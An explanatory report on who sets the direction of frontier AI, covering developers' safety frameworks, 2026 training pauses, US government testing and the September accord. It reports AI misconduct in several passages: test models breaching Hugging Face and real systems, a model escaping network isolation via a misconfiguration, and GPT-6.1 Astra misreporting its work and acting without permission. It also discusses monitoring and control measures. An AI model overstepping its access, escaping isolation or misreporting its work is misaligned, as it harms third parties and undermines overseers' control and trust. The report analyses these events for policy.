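# Whether governments or AI developers will set the direction of frontier AI

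## What it means to set the direction of frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Each runs on a frontier model, a very large program that has learned from text, images and computer code and can write software, answer questions, do research or work through long tasks on its own. Developers are the companies that train these models. The three strongest, all American, are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini).

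Public laboratories do very little of this work. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, sorts a hand-picked list of 95 notable models from 2025 by who made them. Companies made 87 on their own, universities made one, and companies and universities made five together.

Developers make most of the choices about the technology, but the US government has begun to make some of them. In 2023 the Biden administration ordered developers of powerful models to share safety-test results, and in 2026 the Trump administration went further and restricted access to a finished model, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* (2026). Whether such steps set the direction of AI depends on what "direction" covers.

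### Six decisions

"Direction" is too vague a word to test against events, so this report divides it into six choices. For each choice, we can ask who holds the decision right, meaning the power to make that choice, regardless of who owns the company.

1. What to train, and how fast. A developer has a limited stock of chips and splits it between serving customers and building the next model. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and at least $5.93 billion of it went to training, research and the company's own use, by the estimate in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company does not disclose how it decides the split.

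2. How to use a model inside the company. Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's own code in September 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026).

3. When to release a model, and to whom. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding security holes in software, from the general public. It gave access to a chosen group of technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software.

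4. Which uses to allow. Anthropic supplied Claude to the US military for lawful national-security work with two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to a supplier drawing such lines.

5. Which safeguards and values to build in. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, a developer's own published rules tying safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. It requires stronger controls once a model becomes highly capable at hacking, at biology and chemistry, or at improving AI itself. Training also settles which requests a model refuses and how it handles a political argument.

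6. Who receives the profits. The University of Michigan put $20 million into OpenAI early on and saw it become $2 billion, a case that The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* (2026) mentions. That money could have gone to other investors, to staff, or to taxpayers if a government had held the stake.

In practice, settling one of these choices does not settle the others. A contract can permit a use that the model is trained to refuse, so a customer who wins broader permitted uses may gain little unless the developer also changes the safeguards. The gap between internal use and release matters more. The power to block a release does not by itself let a government control how the developer uses the model internally, including to build the next model. Using AI systems to do the research that produces more capable AI systems is called recursive self-improvement. In *Anthropic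 Files Its S-1*, a close reading of Anthropic's prospectus for investors, the commentator thezvi interprets this as the company's core business plan. If that reading is right, a government that monitors only releases will miss much of the company's AI development.

### Ownership and control

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's profits and a vote on who runs it. Companies often separate the two. Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 brought in many new owners but gave them little power. The founders hold a special Class F share, which thezvi expects will let them run the company more or less indefinitely. A trust that Anthropic created to guard its mission takes over once enough founders have left, but founders and employees together can overrule it.

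The same split applies to states. A government that bought a tenth of a developer on ordinary terms would collect a tenth of any dividend but lose any vote in which all the other owners opposed it. With non-voting shares, it would have no vote. A golden share may be worth almost nothing as an investment, but it gives its holder a veto over specified company decisions.

A government can also direct a developer without owning shares in it. The United States owned no part of Anthropic when it directed the company to restrict access to Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 meant for the public. The Cairo Review concludes from this episode that the contest is now about authority rather than ownership. That goes slightly too far, because ownership still largely determines who gets the profits, and President Trump took an interest in public stakes in the leading developers in June 2026. The conclusion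 holds up well for the other five decisions.

Writers on the subject distinguish between total nationalization, in which the state takes full ownership and control of a company or industry, and soft nationalization, in which it gains control step by step through rules, contracts and access, without taking ownership. According to the Cairo Review, soft nationalization is already under way in the United States.

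The softer term doesn't specify how much government involvement is enough for it to apply. Federal staff crash-test cars and set safety standards for them, a comparison that appears in Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (November 2026), but nobody describes the car industry as softly nationalized. Counting decision rights is more exact. A duty to report test results leaves all six choices with the developer, while a government power to stop a release takes one of them away.

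### Why companies built it

The atomic bomb is the obvious contrast, because the US government built it itself. The Manhattan Project of the Second World War employed 130,000 people at its peak and had spent $2.2 billion by the war's end, according to the US Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project*. The state had to pay because no one else would. The project secretly put hundreds of millions of dollars into untried processes. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* describes how General Leslie Groves, the project's director, could count on money as long as the White House backed him. The bomb had one customer and a single use, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, points out in arguing that AI is a different sort of technology.

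A frontier model has millions of customers. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, and it took in another $16.96 billion in the third quarter. Its operating loss that quarter was $567 million, so its operating costs were about $17.5 billion. OpenAI had $10 billion of revenue and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the same quarter, which implies that it spent roughly $21 billion. Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* took the OpenAI revenue and loss figures from company documents.

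Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, which build data centres for AI developers, together expect to make $720–740 billion of capital investments in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Most of this is for AI, but only part of the AI share goes to training frontier models. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) calculates that the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of US national income in its peak year, and that the same share of today's economy would be about $122 billion. The four companies expect to invest about six times that amount in 2026.

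Berg and Ho also argued in July 2025 that even a state project with a budget on the scale of the Apollo moon programme, $244 billion a year, would buy about as much computing hardware as American companies were on course to buy anyway. Pooling the chips that companies already had would by itself bring larger models forward by about a year. Corporate spending has since far exceeded the Apollo figure, which strengthens their point. A government today would struggle to bring more money to frontier AI, but it could use its legal power to pool scattered resources.

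Skilled researchers go where the money is. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million of revenue per employee over the previous year, so it can offer researchers pay that no civil service scale allows. The US government's centre for testing frontier models gets $10 million a year, which OpenAI spends in about an hour.

Commercial demand explains less of this than the revenue figures suggest, because much of the money is a bet on future demand. Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and returned to a loss in the third. It has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, nearly all of it on computing. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that the company's yearly revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup spending on that scale. If it does not, developers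 will need someone else to pay, and a state is one of the few candidates that could afford to.

### Who takes part

The leading developers make all six decisions unless someone takes one away from them. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models in the United States, but they are some way behind the first three.

Developers depend on compute, the chips and computing capacity needed to train and run a model. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent it out through their cloud businesses, and Google also competes as a developer. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity, by Stanford HAI's count, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip. Any of these firms could slow a developer down, even without owning shares in it.

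The White House sets policy by executive order. A June 2026 order invites developers to grant pre-release access, letting the government examine a model before the public gets it. The president can also invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets him direct private production for national defence.

The Commerce Department runs export controls, the rules that require a government licence to send goods, software or technology abroad or to foreign nationals. It also houses the small testing centre with the $10 million budget. The centre was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) for most of 2025 and 2026. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The centre has no permanent head, and two former officials told the Associated Press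 that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

The Pentagon, officially the Department of Defense and now also called the Department of War, is a large customer with strong views about the products it buys. It can shut out a supplier by designating the company a supply chain risk, a formal finding that the company's product endangers government systems. The National Security Agency, the department's electronic intelligence service, reportedly uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

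Congress can turn any of these arrangements into law or forbid them, and it controls the budgets. US states pass their own AI laws, which a federal law can displace (preemption). Courts decide whether the executive branch has the powers it claims, usually some months after it has used them.

The European Union writes binding rules for companies that sell AI in its market, but all of Europe produced only two of the notable models of 2025, compared with 50 from the United States and 30 from China. Chinese developers, like American ones, are mostly private companies, and many of their models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The Chinese government steers these companies through model registration, public purchasing and the allocation of compute, and has so far had little need to own them.

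## How developers govern themselves

Developers make most of the six decisions, so the closest check on them is the one they impose on themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a written safety framework, and OpenAI and Anthropic also each have a body that can, at least formally, overrule management. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back models and training runs at some cost. That year, OpenAI also lost control of a model in testing, and Anthropic dropped its oldest safety promise.

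### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within eight months. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists commitments that recur across such frameworks, including when to test a model and when to halt its development.

OpenAI's process is the easiest to follow, because in August and September 2026 a model called Astra went through every step of it.

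Self-governance starts with a capability threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels, High and Critical, in each area of risk it covers. A High model makes existing routes to severe harm easier, and a Critical model opens new ones. In hacking, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It is also Critical if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target.

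Developers next evaluate their models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on a standard test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra had seen the answers in training, so its staff built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser, and it built an attack that ran commands on the computer once the browser opened a file.

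A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful hacking requests. In tests that used tricks to get round this training, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for the earlier model. The company also added monitors that read the model's reasoning and stop suspicious actions.

At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of staff makes a recommendation, the company's leaders accept or reject it, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can reverse their decision. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were good enough and launched the model within ten days.

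OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the tests and assessed its own safeguards. It hardly needs a waiver, because it can rewrite its Preparedness Framework. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that it was doing so in August. Astra was still under assessment at the time.

Anthropic has moved furthest from this design. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that the company's first policy matched each capability level to a set of safeguards and promised a pause if Anthropic could not put them in place in time. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, separates what Anthropic recommends for the whole industry from what it will do alone. Its own commitments are to publish a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some of them with outside review.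 In these reports, Anthropic argues that the danger from its models is acceptable. That argument replaces the earlier promise to pause, and Anthropic's own management decides whether the argument is good enough. The board can change the policy after consulting the company's trust.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) keeps thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Google's internal bodies judge the response. Frontier Risk reviewed the April 2026 update in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*. It welcomed a tougher security standard but found the new governance section thin and outside accountability limited.

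Developers now also write separate documents to satisfy the law. OpenAI has had its *Frontier Governance Framework* for this purpose since May 2026, and keeps its Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic has a similar pair of documents. The more ambitious promises therefore tend to be in the document that is harder for a court or regulator to enforce.

### If a rival goes ahead

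All three companies have left themselves room to relax if a competitor is less careful.

OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under its own conditions, OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and keep the overall risk from rising.

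Anthropic promises to match or exceed its rivals' protections. It also promises to delay a dangerous model, but only while it believes it has a significant lead. Google's wording was the loosest. In the 2025 versions of its framework, it described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that its own use of them might depend on whether others adopted them too.

OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check from outside, because a rival's release is public. Anthropic's depends on the company's private assessment of where it stands against competitors, and the leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A competitor's new model can end Anthropic's lead the day it is released, and the promise to delay would then no longer apply.

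Anthropic's defence is that if careful developers stop while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their influence. Anthropic (2026) introduced the rewritten policy after more than two years with the old one, arguing in part that no company could meet the highest safety standards alone. This argument is reasonable for any one company, but every company can make it at the same time.

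### Who can overrule management

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to guard Anthropic's mission, and its trustees own no shares in the company. Under the plan Anthropic described in 2023, they would choose a growing number of directors and eventually most of the board. That majority would have let them replace the chief executive. The founders' Class F share is now an obstacle to that, so the trust is a weak safeguard against the present management, though it could still protect against a future one.

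OpenAI began as a charity, which gave the attorneys general of Delaware and California some legal authority over it. When it restructured its for-profit business in October 2025, they could have tried to block the change in court, but they allowed it on conditions. The charity, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and removes the company's directors, although it held only about a quarter of the shares after the restructuring. On safety and security questions, the directors must consider the mission and disregard shareholders' profits. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order extra safeguards or halt a release, even one that the Preparedness Framework would allow. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, is not allowed to sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to its governance.

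No other arrangement formally binds a leading developer as tightly, because officials outside the company can enforce its terms. But its effect depends heavily on the people involved, and at the restructuring everyone on the Foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI's fullest account of its safety process, says that the company's determinations "may be" reviewed with the advisory group and overseen by the committee, but doesn't commit to either.

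Google DeepMind has no equivalent. It is a division of Alphabet, whose founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control just over half of its shareholder votes.

Anthropic's stock market listing changed the pressures on the company more than it changed who is in charge. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its mission against its shareholders' financial interests, and only shareholders can sue over how it does so. Delaware law normally requires them to hold 2% of the stock to sue, which at Anthropic's size would be worth more than $30 billion. For a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough, so far more people can now sue, though courts give directors wide latitude.

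Listing on a stock exchange also makes it riskier for a developer to get some safety statements wrong. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical account of Anthropic's pledges, points out that the company disclosed a training delay in its October prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. In the same prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that safety work could slow it relative to competitors and reduce its revenue.

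### Pauses and delays in 2026

In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test of its hacking skills. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the model as going rogue to complete a task. Anthropic then checked its own records and found that its models had also breached real systems during evaluations.

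OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have stopped the attack, but it had not applied them everywhere in its research environment. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI concedes that its monitoring focused on internal deployments and the largest training runs, and missed other work in which models used tools. The incident happened inside the company, before any release, in the part of development that frameworks had covered least.

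The incident and the Astra results led to the first of several stoppages at OpenAI. The table sets them beside Anthropic's.

| When (2026) | Developer | What it held back | What carried on |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | Access for selected organisations from April |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; its largest run, until 28 August | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
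| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Sales of released models |
| Late September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Further training from the same base model |
| November to January 2027 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Other research and sales |

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, a later stage, the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for success.

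Anthropic's decision on Mythos probably hurt it the most competitively. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote in October that the company had likely given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That is his own estimate, but the delay was plain to customers, who couldn't buy the model.

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that OpenAI's August slowdown may have been the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its hacking ability. OpenAI says the slowdown brought great cost and delay to its research, and it estimates that the new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of whatever it monitors. OpenAI was short of computing capacity anyway, which may have made some of the slowdown easier to accept. Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*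 (2026) reported that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September.

In September, OpenAI stopped work on its most capable models for 11 days after another escape. A research model in training found a misconfiguration in the system that translates internet addresses and used it to get around OpenAI's network isolation, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI had spent August strengthening that kind of barrier.

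OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra at about the same time. Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who explained that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the decision as normal business, because users would not have liked the model. He has a point, since an assistant that misreports its own work is a poor product. The case is therefore weaker evidence of how OpenAI would treat a model that was dangerous but popular.

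By November OpenAI had turned these improvised stops into a procedure. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. Frontier training runs have no live internet access. OpenAI also requests a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risk is acceptable. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

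On 30 November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a full pause was neither feasible nor desirable but that the industry had to slow down. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and to better protect its weights (its trained parameters) from theft. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage in which Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making future models more capable, though safety research is exempt.

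Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it delayed training its latest AI model over safety concerns, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that same day, so the rise is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

### How much time a delay buys

Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, but Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates a median effect of two to three days on when dangerous capabilities arrive.

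Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group with a computer model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it. The group used the model to simulate a pretraining run that starts six weeks late while all other research continues. Because the inputs are uncertain, the outcomes vary widely. The median is two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low.

The number is so small because most of the work continues. Researchers keep looking for better methods, and the delayed training run can use whatever they find. They lose only the help the new model would have given them in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that it would have made them 6% faster than the model they already have. Going without it for 42 days would then set them back 42 × 0.06, or about two and a half days of progress.

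The 14-day wait does more, if Anthropic keeps it up, because it applies to each new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model. In that model, a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the low end of what Amodei wants the law to require, delays it by about four months. Amodei had earlier argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

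All these figures depend on one group's model of a process that nobody has observed. They needn't contradict Amodei, though, because he is considering what Anthropic might lose, such as six weeks to OpenAI, while Lifland is estimating how much everyone else would benefit. A developer acting alone can give up a lot for very little delay. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic wanted the time for. Using the six weeks to make its weights hard to steal would be worthwhile even if the next model arrived almost on schedule.

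*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) relays a warning from Anthropic that developers facing a limit on pretraining would try to get more out of reinforcement learning. Developers have already improved models this way. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 were about equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 149 on a measure of overall capability, compared with 127 for GPT-4o, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

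### Inside knowledge and its gaps

The strongest argument for self-governance is that the company learns of a problem first and can act on it at once. OpenAI paused work on Astra on 7 August, the day it concluded that the model might be Critical. A government agency would first have had to find out that Astra existed. When OpenAI's monitors flag a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and if they can't, the company expects them to stop the activity. A central control can now cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

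But companies can miss risks in their own models. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report in October 2026, with access to material left out of the public version. It agreed on balance that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low, more because the models were not yet capable enough to cause one than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

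That finding is serious because, under its current policy, Anthropic relies on such reports to judge whether it may go ahead. However, METR's ability to make the criticism counts in Anthropic's favour. Outside reviewers still see less than staff do. Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers have let in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, but have not given them the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

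Some employees with full access left. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Responding to the public alarm, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he considered current models low-risk. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

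Two resignations aren't enough to tell whether a company is reckless. OpenAI had just paused twice, so its reply is true, though limited. Robinson's complaint is harder to dismiss than most because outsiders know OpenAI's safety record largely through reports Robinson's team wrote.

### Rivals and second thoughts

No company can make its competitors stop. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasts OpenAI's August pause with Meta's acceleration in the same week. A month earlier, 1,224 employees of frontier developers had signed an open letter, reprinted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They wrote that every company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support work on tools for slowing all the companies down together. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

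The companies have looked for ways to coordinate but have not yet agreed on a joint pause. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might seek a voluntary pause with its rivals. When Amodei proposed coordinated pacing that month, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a shared body for safety standards by early 2027. An agreement between competitors to limit progress could break competition law, so Amodei's proposal included an antitrust waiver, which only the government can grant.

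Even developers willing to cooperate would struggle to check on one another. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* observes that a data centre training the next model looks, from outside, just like one answering users' questions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested common limits based partly on how well a model predicts text, which can be measured. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports the idea but ranks it below other ways of slowing down, partly because developers could game the measure.

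Anthropic's six-week delay has the same weakness. Outsiders didn't see the original November date, as Tech Trenches points out, and they won't see the day training starts. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to go ahead.

Anthropic can also change its own rules, and it has done so before. It dropped its September 2023 promise to pause in February 2026, when competition had become fierce enough for the promise to matter. Between February and July 2026, the policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4. Some revisions are sensible, since Anthropic could hardly have anticipated Astra when it wrote the framework in 2023. But it can weaken its rules as quickly as it can improve them, in a few weeks, and neither the trust nor the new shareholders can easily stop its founders from doing so. Amodei himself writes that nobody should rely on large technology companies' self-regulation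 as a complete solution, and he wants the government to have the power to block both releases and internal training.

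## Voluntary testing and the White House accord

President Trump has so far declined to give the government the power to block models, which Amodei wants it to have. His administration instead asks developers to let officials examine new models, and the leading developers mostly agree. Developers get expert testing and some goodwill from a government that buys their products and can restrict their sales. Officials learn what a model can do before most customers do, so they know when to ask its developer to hold it back.

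### Testing by agreement

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test models and write standards. The Trump administration renamed it CAISI in June 2025. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* lists its new tasks, which include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for national security risks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as ending the use of national security as a pretext for regulation.

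OpenAI and Anthropic made agreements with the institute in 2024. On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, to test their models before release, according to AI Law Wiki (2026). Microsoft already tests its own models, but its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, told CNN (2026) that CAISI adds technical, scientific and national security expertise.

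Developers can ignore CAISI's findings, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that the rest of the government can too. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the Commerce Department forced the company to withdraw Fable 5, but the results had little influence on that decision. People the president listens to, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary, mattered more.

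In April 2026 the White House removed CAISI's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department deleted the part of its website that described the new testing agreements. In June officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. CAISI was still not publishing them in November.

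CAISI's British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, can't compel developers either, but its work is easier to see. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found but none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that it couldn't publish, but outsiders can't tell.

In October the White House planned to bring three senior CAISI officials onto its own staff, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The move could get the testers more attention, and perhaps more money. It would also make it easier for political staff to soften findings they disliked.

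### The order of 2 June 2026

Trump rejected a tougher order on 21 May, hours before he was due to sign it, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, as the lobbying firm BGR recounts in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). An earlier draft asked for 90 days of access to new models. The order he signed on 2 June cut that to about a month, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026).

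*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in full in the Federal Register, provides for a "classified benchmarking process to assess the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency decides, after consulting other officials, when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Because the benchmark is about hacking, a model is not covered for being able to help someone make a pathogen or for deceiving its users.

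Developers can then choose to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Under the order's wording, the period ends when the first trusted partners get the model, which is earlier than the public release that news reports usually describe. A developer that offered only two days would still be within the terms. Developers can also work with officials to choose the trusted partners, which gives the government a say in who gets a model first.

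This part of the order gives officials no power to approve or block a release, and it does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. If the tests go badly, officials can ask for changes or more time, but the developer can refuse. The order also preserves "the authority granted by law to an executive department or agency", so the government keeps the legal powers it already had, including the export controls it used against Fable 5.

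### A framework that few people can read

The order gave agencies 60 days to turn these provisions into a working framework, and they finished by early August. On 4 August White House staff went through it with invited companies. The White House does not plan to publish the framework, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026).

Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from leaks. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. The framework defines neither condition clearly, and it does not cover open-weight models. Models under review must be kept in high-security environments, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses them. Officials from several parts of the administration conduct the review.

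The framework was still unpublished in September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that neither the administration nor the companies have to release test results or say who took part. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month, but the administration then declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

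Some of this secrecy is defensible. Semafor's *View* argues that the review mainly gives the government advance notice of what is coming, and that knowledge of new hacking methods is worth keeping private. Developers could also easily train models on published test questions. The Cato Institute replies that the point of an outside evaluation is to let the public know whether a developer's safety claims hold up, which a secret one can't do. Both points are right, but they concern different parts of the framework. The government could keep its hacking tests classified and still publish which models it covers, who reviews them and how long a review takes.

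Secrecy also favours the companies that attended the briefing. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that firms that missed it may not volunteer because they know too little about the process. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports critics' warning that the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start.

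### When a request becomes a requirement

In June, before the framework existed, two White House offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, although the order signed three weeks earlier had created no approval process.

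OpenAI agreed, and described the arrangement as voluntary. "At their request, we are starting with a limited preview," the company wrote in an announcement quoted by Fortune (2026), adding that it had told the government which partners were taking part. But it also wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" (*OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*). Sam Altman told staff that he hoped to release the model more widely a couple of weeks later, and by July the government had approved it.

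No law required OpenAI to wait, but a request can amount to a requirement if refusing would hurt the developer more than complying and the developer has nobody to appeal to. The first condition probably held in June, because the government had just shown with Fable 5 that it was willing to compel a developer. Fear of the same treatment can't fully explain OpenAI's decision, because Axios' source said that OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

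The second condition held more clearly. A company that is refused a licence can usually demand reasons and challenge them in court. OpenAI had no refusal to challenge, because it had formally made the decision itself. The Next Web argues that companies also can't publicly contest the review under the August framework, because its benchmarks are classified and its thresholds are undisclosed.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the result a "de facto licensing regime". That slightly overstates it, because under a licensing law, releasing a model without permission would itself be illegal. Here the government would have to find another legal power to block a release and use it openly, and the developer could then sue. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, more carefully calls the order a voluntary framework with mandatory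 implications. That description fits GPT-5.6 well, because for a few weeks the government had much of the control over the model's release without any formal power to take it.

OpenAI's attitude to reviews had softened by September. It submitted Astra for one, and Altman called the process "productive".

### The accord of 29 September

Trump then shifted more of the work to the companies. After a summer of hacking incidents and public warnings from AI developers' staff, he invited technology executives to the White House on 29 September. Six of them signed a one-page accord with him: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump.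 Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

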